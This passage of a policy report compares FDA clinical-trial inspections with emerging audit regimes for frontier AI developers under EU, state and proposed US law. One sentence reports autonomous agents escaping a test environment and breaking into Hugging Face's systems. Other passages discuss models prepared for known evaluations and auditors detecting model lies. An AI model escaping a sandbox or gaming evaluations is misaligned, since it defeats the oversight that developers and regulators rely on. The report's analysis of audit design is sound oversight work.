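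Nine visits are much better at detecting widespread problems. If 30 of the 153 sites were bad, nine random visits would have about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Problems on that scale are the most likely to change a trial's result, so a few visits protect the approval decision better than they protect the patients at any particular site. There are few enough frontier AI developers for a regulator to visit all of them every year, but it would still have to choose which of many thousands of test runs to check at each company.

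### The Ventavia allegations

Ventavia Research Group, a Texas company, ran three of the vaccine trial's sites, none of which were among the nine inspected. Brook Jackson worked there as a regional director for about two weeks in September 2020. She alleged that the company falsified data, staff could have learned who received the vaccine, some vaccinators were poorly trained, and staff were slow to follow up side effects. She complained to the FDA on 25 September, and Ventavia dismissed her the same day. Paul Thacker reported her story in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, in November 2021, using her photographs and internal company documents. Two other former employees, speaking anonymously, supported much of her account.

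Ventavia said the allegations had already been investigated and were unsubstantiated. Pfizer said its own investigation had found nothing that would invalidate the data.

In January 2021 Jackson sued Ventavia, Pfizer and Icon, a CRO on the trial, under the False Claims Act, the law that Dinesh Thakur had used against Ranbaxy. The government declined to join the case. A federal judge dismissed it in March 2023, partly because the government had kept paying for the vaccine after the FDA knew about the allegations. Jackson filed a new version, which the judge dismissed in August 2024 at the Justice Department's request. She appealed. Neither ruling decided whether her allegations were true.

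Even on the worst assumptions, the alleged misconduct would have changed the trial's main result only slightly. In the main analysis, eight people who received the vaccine and 162 who received the placebo caught COVID-19, an efficacy of 95 per cent. Ventavia had enrolled about 1,000 people, so about 500 of them would have received the vaccine. If the vaccine had done nothing for those 500 and staff had hidden every resulting case, they would have hidden about four cases, based on the placebo group's rate. Counting those four would lower the efficacy to about 93 per cent.

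This calculation doesn't cover side effects or sites where nobody complained. The FDA's nine inspections also gave it little assurance about the data. According to its published summary, inspectors could verify the data only to a limited extent because the trial was still running. Visiting Ventavia would have added at most three sites, and inspectors could have compared Jackson's photographs and documents with the records during the trial. The drug centre alone receives 600 to 800 referrals a year, mostly routine reports from ethics committees, so the agency can't follow up on everything. But it told GAO that it gives priority to complaints about possible falsification, and Jackson's was about an unusually important trial.

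### What grades inspectors give

Few inspections end in the worst grade, official action indicated (OAI). The FDA gives these figures for clinical investigators:

| Fiscal year | Inspections | NAI | VAI | OAI | OAI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 544 | 429 | 110 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 2021 | 437 | 350 | 82 | 5 | 1.1% |
| 2022 | 504 | 408 | 87 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 681 | 536 | 136 | 9 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 | 2.5% |

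The rise in the share reflects only ten more bad grades in 2024 than in 2020, so it is weak evidence that trials got worse. Sponsors and CROs do even better. In fiscal 2024 the FDA graded 99 inspections of them and gave 83 NAI, 15 VAI and one OAI. Over all five years, it gave four OAI grades in 432 inspections.

Inspectors mostly find departures from the protocol, poor records, and failures to account for the drug or report side effects. *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites* (Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio) reviews the 42 warning letters that followed research inspections from fiscal 2019 to the end of 2024. Of these, 25 cited a failure to follow the protocol, and 13 cited starting a trial without first filing an investigational application. Some of the doctors in those 13 cases thought they were only practising medicine, or that a food supplement was not a drug.

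Inspection grades can also fail to reflect fraud. Contract laboratories produced some of the worst false data of the past 15 years, yet only one of 137 bioequivalence inspections in fiscal 2024 received an OAI, partly because of the gap in the regulations for generic drug studies. Another 63, or 46 per cent, received the milder grade, VAI, up from 19 per cent in fiscal 2020.

### Recommendations that reviewers soften

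GAO found that from fiscal 2012 to 2020 the drug centre downgraded nearly 60 per cent of the OAI grades that inspectors recommended. About 3 per cent of inspections ended with an OAI grade, while inspectors had recommended one for about 6 per cent, by a rough calculation from GAO's figures.

The pattern dates back to at least fiscal 2000, and it varies within the agency. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the drug centre changed 133 of 195 OAI recommendations (68 per cent) in fiscal 2000 to 2005, while the device centre changed 62 of 271 (23 per cent). The same field force inspected for both centres. Inspectors may have overstated the problems in drug trials more often, but it's at least as likely that the two centres had different standards. The drug centre also changed 26 per cent of the inspectors' NAI recommendations after finding violations that the inspectors had missed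 or thought insignificant, so it was not simply lenient.

FDA officials gave GAO several reasons for softening a grade. A doctor may find a missing document after the inspector has left. A vague protocol may permit what the inspector took for a violation, or the violation may have had little effect on the patients or the data. These reasons are sensible, and the reviewers see evidence that the inspector didn't have. A review of 668 files for the 2007 report also found a weaker reason, that the site had promised to improve, which does not make the data it had already collected more reliable. FDA seldom checked such promises, at least for devices, where it made 36 follow-up visits after 1,048 inspections that found violations.

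The process also discourages inspectors from recommending the worst grade. They typically have 30 days to write a report, but only five if they recommend OAI, so an inspector with a doubtful case and another trip the following week has a good reason to propose VAI. Of the 15 inspectors GAO interviewed, ten said they had to collect extra evidence or argue their case with reviewers, and six thought some of the people they inspected were escaping responsibility. The group is small, and inspectors whose recommendations have been overruled are not neutral judges of the reviewers.

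An inspection's grade doesn't determine what the FDA does with the data. In a preliminary analysis of brand-name applications that had inspections in fiscal 2015 to 2019, the FDA found that its reviewers had recommended steps such as excluding data or asking for more information in 21 per cent of cases. An application usually has several inspections, so this figure is not directly comparable with the 3 per cent of inspections graded OAI, but inspections seem to affect approval decisions much more often than the grades alone would suggest.

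### Reading a low rate

If only 2 or 3 per cent of inspections end badly, it may be because most trials are honest and careful, because inspectors miss most of the serious problems, or because reviewers grade those problems leniently. The contract laboratories Semler and Synapse had both passed earlier inspections, which supports the second explanation. The softened grades give some support to the third.

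A drop in 2018 suggests that the share of inspections classified as OAI (official action indicated) may have little to do with the trials themselves. The share was between 3 and 7 per cent each year from fiscal 2012 to 2017, and 1 to 2 per cent from 2018 to 2020. Officials could not give GAO a specific reason, but they pointed out that the FDA had created a specialised team of research inspectors in 2017 and that sponsors' monitoring had been improving. Better monitoring should reduce violations gradually, so a sudden drop straight after a reorganisation is easier to explain by a change in who inspected and how they judged what they found.

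The FDA chooses sites it thinks are risky, so if its choices are good, the rate of serious problems should be lower among all sites than among those it inspects. If dishonest sites look safer than honest ones, the rate among all sites could be higher. The agency could find out by choosing some sites at random. If inspectors visited 300 random sites and found no serious problem at any of them, the FDA could be 95 per cent confident that they would find one at no more than about 1 per cent of all sites. It would still not know how many problems its inspectors had missed.

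## Announced and unannounced inspections

Inspectors can miss a false record if the site had time to repair it before they arrived. The FDA almost never warns American drug factories of an inspection, but it has generally given foreign factories notice, sometimes as much as 12 weeks, according to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022). Clinical trial sites usually get a few days' notice.

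The FDA said in a May 2025 press release that it announces domestic inspections only in specific programmes and cases, to make sure the right records and staff will be there. That reason applies more to clinics than to factories. A factory runs all week and keeps its batch records on the premises, but a doctor who finished a trial two years ago may be busy with patients, the study coordinator may have changed jobs, and the charts may be stored off site. An inspector with five days at the site could spend two of them waiting for records.

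The reasons for announcing inspections abroad in advance are mostly practical. Sweeney's *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025) lists visas, travel, inspectors' safety, translators and the high cost of a wasted trip. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) adds unreliable transport in remote areas and the need for an escort in restricted economic zones.

### What a site can do with a warning

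In a factory, inspectors want to see work in progress. With a few weeks' notice, managers can clean the rooms, fix the equipment and tell everyone to follow the procedures until the inspection ends. Several inspectors told GAO that notice makes it harder to see how a factory normally operates.

Most trials are over by the time inspectors come, so a clinic can tidy only its records. A coordinator can quickly forge a missing signature or throw away the leftover tablets of invented patients. Inventing a whole visit is much harder, because other people's records have to match it. An audit trail also makes late changes visible, since an inspector can look for a burst of entries between the announcement and the inspection. Advance notice therefore does the most damage where the records are on paper, or where one party holds the only copy and can delete it. The contractor in the Applied Therapeutics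 case did so two days after the FDA announced an inspection. A frontier AI developer with the only copy of its evaluation logs would have the same opportunity.

Unannounced inspections might also deter poor record-keeping, because a site that could be inspected on any day has to keep its records in order all the time instead of waiting for notice of a visit. This is plausible but hard to test, and nearly all the comparisons of announced and unannounced inspections come from factories.

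### India, 2014 and 2015

Altaf Lal became head of the FDA's India office in mid-2013 and proposed that every inspection in the country be unannounced or carried out at short notice. The agency ran the scheme from January 2014 to August 2015, giving factories one business day's warning or less. Staff in the India office had leaked information to the industry, so the official who ran the scheme arranged the inspectors' travel through the American embassy, according to an extract from Katherine Eban's book in Newsweek (2019).

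The first target was a Ranbaxy plant in northern India that had been responsible for glass fragments in millions of generic Lipitor tablets. The inspectors planned to arrive on a Monday but went on the Sunday because they feared the plant had heard about the visit. They expected a quiet laboratory but found dozens of workers backdating documents, according to another extract quoted by the blog Chemjobber (2019).

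If the workers were preparing for Monday, inspectors arriving one day later would have read the finished documents instead of catching the backdating. It would also mean that news of the visit had leaked, and that an officially unannounced visit can fail to surprise anyone. But this is one visit, to a plant the FDA already had good reason to distrust, and both extracts come from the same author.

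In August 2015, after 19 months of short-notice visits, the FDA decided not to extend the scheme. It could not show whether these visits worked better than visits with longer notice. It told GAO that it had lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating the results, and that it needed to analyse the data collected so far. The agency kept two of the new practices: factories no longer help to arrange inspectors' travel, and colleagues brief inspectors before they go.

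### The second attempt

Congress told the FDA to try again and set aside $3.5 million for it in fiscal 2021. GAO reviewed the plans and worried that the agency would repeat its mistake. As of September 2021, the FDA had not settled the design. It could not learn much from its past inspections, because until June 2020 its database had no field for whether a visit was announced. GAO recommended that the FDA decide beforehand what to measure, how to collect and analyse the data, and how to judge whether the results would hold on a larger scale. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, agreed.

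GAO also pointed out that inspectors abroad often rely on translators supplied by the factory. An unannounced inspection loses part of its advantage if the inspector has to ask the quality manager to translate. The FDA planned a separate trial of independent translators in China.

Unannounced visits under the new pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). These counts do not include the grades needed to compare announced and unannounced inspections. In October 2025, when the pilot had been running for three and a half years, Sweeney, a senior official in the FDA's inspectorate, reported that it was about 61 per cent complete and that the evaluation was still in progress.

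In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad, without waiting for an evaluation of whether they find more fraud. The commissioner, Marty Makary, called the old practice a "double standard". There is a reasonable case for not waiting, because fairness to American factories is reason enough to treat foreign ones the same way, whether or not unannounced inspections find more fraud.

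Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, give the shares for the FDA's offices in the two countries. The last column is calculated from their figures:

| Office | Period | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Fiscal 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 65 |
| India | Fiscal 2026, part of the year | 76 | 87% | about 66 |
| China | Fiscal 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 36 |
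| China | Fiscal 2026, part of the year | 114 | 61% | about 70 |

In India, the unannounced share of inspections rose mainly because announced visits fell from about 74 to about 10. Unannounced visits had only just matched the previous year's total, although the year was not over. An FDA official later said that unannounced drug inspections in China and India had increased in fiscal 2026 (RAPS, *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*). The change is still large, since nearly 90 per cent of the agency's foreign inspections in fiscal 2023 were announced (Fortune, 2024).

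The FDA's ability to inspect foreign factories unannounced is limited. *Commissioner Makary Renews Tough Talk About Instituting Unannounced Foreign Inspections* (Claud and Dormer, 2025) notes that the agency has no legal authority to demand entry to a foreign factory, although it can threaten to block the factory's products. It also has to coordinate with the local health authorities, and China has withheld visas. An inspector who needs a visa can't easily surprise a factory that has contacts in the government issuing it. Inspectors based permanently in the country avoid this problem, but there are few of them.

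### Why the raw figures mislead

According to the FDA, inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance notice. Fortune reports that in fiscal 2023 they found serious problems at 6 per cent of the sites they visited worldwide and 11 per cent of those in India. Inspectors can therefore find serious problems even when firms are warned. These figures can't show how much firms hide when warned, because foreign and domestic plants differ in more than the notice they get.

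The FDA chooses which plants to inspect partly by risk, so surprise inspections can find problems more often than announced ones even if the surprise itself makes no difference. Suppose that one in five risky plants has a serious problem, against one in 20 of the others, and that inspectors find every problem with or without a warning. If 70 per cent of surprise visits but only 20 per cent of announced visits go to risky plants, surprise visits will find problems 15.5 per cent of the time and announced visits 8 per cent.

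The error can also run the other way and make a warning look harmless. Suppose a warning lets half of the plants with problems hide them, and the FDA sends 80 per cent of its announced visits and 20 per cent of its surprise visits to risky plants. Announced visits will then find problems 8.5 per cent of the time and surprise visits 8 per cent.

Announced and unannounced inspections may also be done by different inspectors. The FDA planned to use staff from its offices in India and China for the pilot, while inspectors from the United States make most other foreign visits. If the resident inspectors are stricter or know the local plants better, their results will make surprise look more effective than it is.

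The FDA could solve most of this by choosing at random which of the plants due for a visit to warn, and sending the same inspectors to both groups. If inspectors would find serious problems at 10 per cent of plants with a warning and 20 per cent without, the FDA would need about 200 visits of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Indian pilot had 94 surprise visits and 20 others by May 2024. Even if the true rate for those others was 10 per cent, 20 visits would have about a one in eight chance of finding no serious problems.

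*When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) summarises studies of how often inspectors visit, but none of them estimates the effect of arriving unannounced. One found that the frequency of inspections predicts a plant's later quality and that complacent inspectors do harm. Another found that more frequent monitoring improved the products of American generic drug plants, but with diminishing returns.

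### When inspections stopped

The pandemic provided a rough test of what happens without inspections. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues studied FDA drug quality inspections from 2012 to 2022 in the journal *Health Affairs*. Eglovitch (2023), in *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*, reports that foreign inspections in 2022 were 79 per cent below their 2019 level and domestic ones 35 per cent below. The share ending in the worst grade, OAI, had been 14 per cent for domestic and 9 per cent for foreign inspections in 2019. Both shares doubled by 2021. (American plants did worse than foreign ones in 2019, the reverse of the FDA's more recent comparison, which is another reason not to read much into either.)

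Cuddy and colleagues found that plants comply less well as the time since their last inspection grows. But they think the FDA's choice of plants, rather than a collapse in quality while inspectors stayed away, may explain the jump in bad grades. The agency was visiting only the plants it considered most urgent, and these were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as the plants it did not inspect.

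The study also allows an accidental comparison of announced and unannounced inspections. From July 2020 the FDA announced all of its inspections to protect its staff. This mainly affected American factories, because foreign inspections had mostly been announced already. The share of bad grades doubled both at home and abroad, whereas it should have risen less at home if surprise were very important. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because the urgent cases at home may have been worse than those abroad, and the numbers were small. The FDA made only about 55 foreign drug inspections in fiscal 2021, going by GAO's figures, so a doubling from 9 to 18 per cent would amount to about five extra bad grades.

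### China's self-inspection order

China warned companies before inspecting their clinical trials. On 22 July 2015 its drug regulator, then called the China Food and Drug Administration, listed 1,622 pending applications and ordered the companies behind them to recheck their trial data. They had about a month to report or withdraw before inspections began, and the regulator threatened to punish anyone whose data turned out to be false. The order became known as "722", after its date. Companies withdrew most of the applications.

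Companies submitted these applications when they thought an inspection was unlikely. Once one looked almost certain, they gave up years of work rather than face it. This is the strongest sign in the evidence that the prospect of inspection changes what companies are willing to submit, and the effect didn't depend on surprise.

A withdrawn application doesn't prove fraud, although some news reports concluded from the withdrawals that 80 per cent of Chinese trial data was fabricated. A company might withdraw because it knew the data were false, because a hospital had lost the charts, because the trial fell short of a standard that nobody had enforced when it began, or because the drug was no longer worth pursuing. Suppose that 30 of 100 applications contain false data and another 40 are honest but badly documented. If all 70 are withdrawn, fewer than half of the withdrawals involve fraud. A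 company also lost little by withdrawing, since it could repeat the trial and apply again, so even a small doubt was a good reason to withdraw.

In 2017, after extending the checks to later applications, the regulator reported that inspectors suspected false data in about one in eight of the roughly 300 applications they had examined. The companies behind those applications had been warned and had chosen to go ahead rather than withdraw. Either they thought they could get past the inspectors or they didn't know what their contractors had done.

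The order's effect is hard to isolate because it applied to everyone on the list, and the regulator was tightening its standards and clearing a large backlog at the same time. Unlike a surprise visit, the order also let companies withdraw without showing their records, so the regulator removed a great deal of doubtful data without learning who had falsified what. That may be a good outcome for a regulator mainly concerned with keeping bad drugs off the market, but not if the same laboratories go on to run the repeat studies.

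### Sites the FDA cannot inspect

The FDA's immediate problem with foreign trial sites is gaining access. In *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional*, published on 2 September 2026, the heads of the agency's drug, biologics, device and cancer centres wrote that foreign sites are harder and more expensive to inspect in the same way as American ones, including without notice, and that the FDA must be able to validate data before relying on them. According to BioSpace, three patients had died in separate gene therapy trials in China, and members of Congress had asked the agency to reject Chinese trial data unless it had recently audited the site.

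The FDA could already refuse data from a site it was not allowed to inspect. Officials have mostly added more inspections and public disclosure. The agency will conduct more foreign research inspections, including of early-stage trials, and adjust its risk criteria for particular countries, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026). It has put more research inspectors in its China office. It will also disclose when a site denies access or attaches conditions that the FDA cannot accept. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* gives the example of requiring inspectors to endorse geopolitical principles unrelated to the inspection.

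This puts the pressure on sponsors, who can choose sites where inspectors are welcome. It needs no right of entry, and it's much more practical than what the members of Congress wanted. The FDA has inspected so few foreign sites that requiring a recent audit would exclude nearly all Chinese data, good and bad. It is also hard on an honest hospital whose government refuses the visas. Inspectors are not shut out of China entirely, though. Goodwin notes that the FDA inspected three Chinese investigators from a trial run entirely in China before it approved the cancer drug penpulimab in April 2025. The steps that Applied Clinical Trials lists do not include surprise visits to trial sites.

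### One-day visits

In April 2026 the FDA began testing one-day assessments as a different way to reach more sites. The pilot covers clinical research as well as food and drug factories. Richardson and Snow (2026), in *One Day at a Time*, report that artificial intelligence identifies lower-risk facilities for the pilot in the United States and abroad. Inspectors can stay longer if they find something serious. The FDA (2026) reports that they had made about 46 of these visits by late April, and that most ended in the best grade, NAI. Makary described the visits as screening and said "The idea is we can do more inspections" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings*, 2026).

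Short inspections of several sites can be more likely to find fraud than a long inspection of one. Suppose one of five trial sites has four false charts among its 40, and the inspector can spot a false chart on reading it. An inspector who spends five days at one randomly chosen site and reads 20 charts has a one in five chance of choosing the bad site and then a 95 per cent chance of finding a false chart, or 19 per cent overall. An inspector who spends one day at each of the five sites and reads four charts at each has about a 36 per cent chance of finding one.

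The gain would be smaller in practice, because travel already takes up half of inspectors' working time and five short trips require more travel than one long one. A rushed inspector may also read four charts less carefully than an unhurried one reads 20, and could easily have missed the late scores in Alfaro's case. A one-day visit to a clinic almost has to be announced, since an inspector who spent the morning waiting for charts would have little time left to read them. Because the pilot selects low-risk sites, the FDA should expect good grades whether or not one day is enough. The agency plans to track how often assessments turn into longer inspections, but to find out what a single day misses, it would have to send a second inspector for a full visit to some of the sites that passed.

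## Proposals and laws for inspecting AI developers

An FDA inspector can enter a clinic, question nurses and copy patient charts. The AI laws passed so far split similar powers among different people or omit them. In the European Union, officials can test a company's model themselves. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor to read their files.

Retesting a model, like retesting a Ranbaxy tablet, can work even if the company's records are false. Reading the company's files can show whether it ran the tests it reported and how, which is closer to what a trial inspector does.

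### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 through its AI Office, the only body with that power, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

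Officials normally start by asking for documents under Article 91. If the documents don't settle whether the company complies, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also do so to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU, for instance after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientists. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Article 92 unchanged, according to the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 92*. A request for access must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for refusing. There is no minimum notice, so the Commission can set a short deadline, but it can't inspect unannounced because the company has to provide the access.

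The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's source code, the machines that host it, and its weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. The Commission can also ask for every kind of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. Switching off a log would be serious misconduct in a clinical trial, but here a company that could read the evaluators' questions might prepare the model for them. The drawback is that the company would have no record of its own to use in disputing the results.

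Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if it sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

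Article 92 and the regulation's rules on access cover the model and the systems around it, but not visits to offices or interviews with staff. The Commission could establish that a model helps novices make a weapon, but to find out whether the company had known this and left it out of its report, it would mostly depend on documents the company sent. Companies that voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply are expected to keep a description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after a model's release. An inspector would find this description less useful than the evaluation log, just as a trial report is less useful than the patients' charts.

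### Three American states

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Companies must also follow their frameworks and report serious incidents. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

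Both laws rely mainly on developers' own assessments and disclosures (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026), and neither requires an outside audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. It recommends that the state strengthen its means of evaluation and get fuller reports of serious incidents.

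California may learn little about AI incidents through its reporting law. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the incident did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the law defines a critical incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk.

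Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law copies much of the other two and adds a compulsory audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act, including by following its own framework, and describes any material departures and the company's internal controls.

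Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

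The penalties match New York's. A $3 million penalty is 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.015 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. That is unlikely to deter a large developer, although a public lawsuit might.

The act's whistleblower rules could matter as much as the audit, because employees at Ranbaxy and Cetero told the FDA where to look. Developers may not punish employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, and large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These rules cover only staff responsible for assessing or handling the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who only ran the tests might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

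Virginia and California have also enacted laws that prepare for audits without requiring any, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors. California will convene working groups to set standards for auditors and create a register, and only auditors on the register may offer AI audits.

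### The FRONTIER Act and the companies' promise

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and it went to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers. A developer that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit much like the Illinois one, except that the auditor could also interview staff and examine the company's systems. A developer that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" with a government licence. The verifier would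 report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, as the outside data expert had to under Ranbaxy's consent decree.

The verifier would also decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. At the FDA, inspectors check the records and reviewers weigh benefits against risks, but the bill would give both jobs to one private firm.

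A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce earlier findings, and could read the verifier's full report and supporting materials. The power to order these assessments is the bill's closest equivalent to a for-cause inspection. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

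The sponsors say the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement in September, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. One weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the size thresholds but not lower them (the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), so a company that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power could stay outside the law.

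Audits may begin sooner because the companies have promised them. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the six (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company that hired an auditor but gave the firm very little to read would still have kept its promise.

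### What an audit would involve

These laws and promises use the word "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an outside party rigorously checking a developer's safety and security claims, and checking its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper calls for auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can cause harm inside the company before its release. Auditors would see the insides of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power and the records of decisions, and they would interview staff. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that examine AI models, and those organisations stand to gain if audits become normal.

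Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This is the highest level anyone reaches today, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more private information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon be audited at this level. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

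Trial inspectors consider the possibility that the sponsor or the doctor is lying, so their work is closer to the upper levels than to AAL-1. But AAL-4 requires more than drug regulators have achieved. By its own count, Semler had been through six FDA inspections before anyone found the spreadsheet of swapped samples. A realistic aim for AI is probably to make deception difficult and risky.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions they were based on change. An AI company may alter its model soon after an audit. Trial inspectors rarely have this problem because the trial is usually over when they arrive.

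Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much an auditor needs. They built simulated auditors, small neural networks each trained to carry out one audit task, and varied how much of the model's internal activity the auditor could access, how many queries it could send, and how large the auditing network was. A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, so an auditor might receive only the final answer or also the activity in some of the hidden layers.

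| Task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and a larger auditor |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's real answer or its answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing inside, especially the early layers |
| Detect lies in a chatbot's replies | 4 large language models | Seeing one hidden layer; further layers added little |

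The second task is the software equivalent of putting one volunteer's blood in another's tube, and it is the task where seeing inside the model was decisive. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain, with a company that won't open its model offering more questions or computing power instead. That looks reasonable for measuring fairness but poor for detecting fraud, because the auditor would give up the view inside the model, which it most needs. The evidence is still thin, since the models in the first two tasks were tiny and the researchers already knew the right answers. They tested only access to models, but they note that the same method could cover documents and logs, which a trial inspector would ask for first.

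### How the powers compare

| | FDA research inspection | EU AI Act | Illinois, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Government inspectors | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Auditor hired by the company | Auditor hired by the company, plus a licensed verifier for the largest |
| What they see | Records, computer systems, premises, staff | The model and its systems; documents on request | Materials reasonably necessary | Records, systems, staff |
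| Notice | Usually a few days | Deadline set in each request | Yearly audit | Yearly audit; reports every six months for the largest; extra ones on demand |
| What the government gets | Copies of the records | What it asked for | Redacted report | Full report on the largest |
| Main sanction | Refusing the data | Fine; keeping the model off the market | Fine of up to $3 million | Daily fine; emergency suspension |

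The EU comes closest to clinical trial inspections in who inspects, while the FRONTIER Act comes closest in what inspectors could see. The case for inspecting AI developers in the same way rests mostly on two practical differences between trials and AI that favour AI.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want oversight of only the largest developers, and there are few of them. The FDA had 102 research inspectors in fiscal 2023 for hundreds of thousands of trial sites. The same number of inspectors divided among the six companies in the accord would give each company 17, enough to work there all year.

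But inspectors who work at one company all year may stop being independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with the right to publish and access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators would come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle, called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regulators could rotate inspectors every year or so, but each new team would have to learn a complicated company from the beginning.

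The other difference is that AI records are electronic from the start. An auditor would not have to decipher charts or fetch boxes from storage, and could search every test run for a pattern in an afternoon. The Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act both require developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, so that others can verify the claims more easily.

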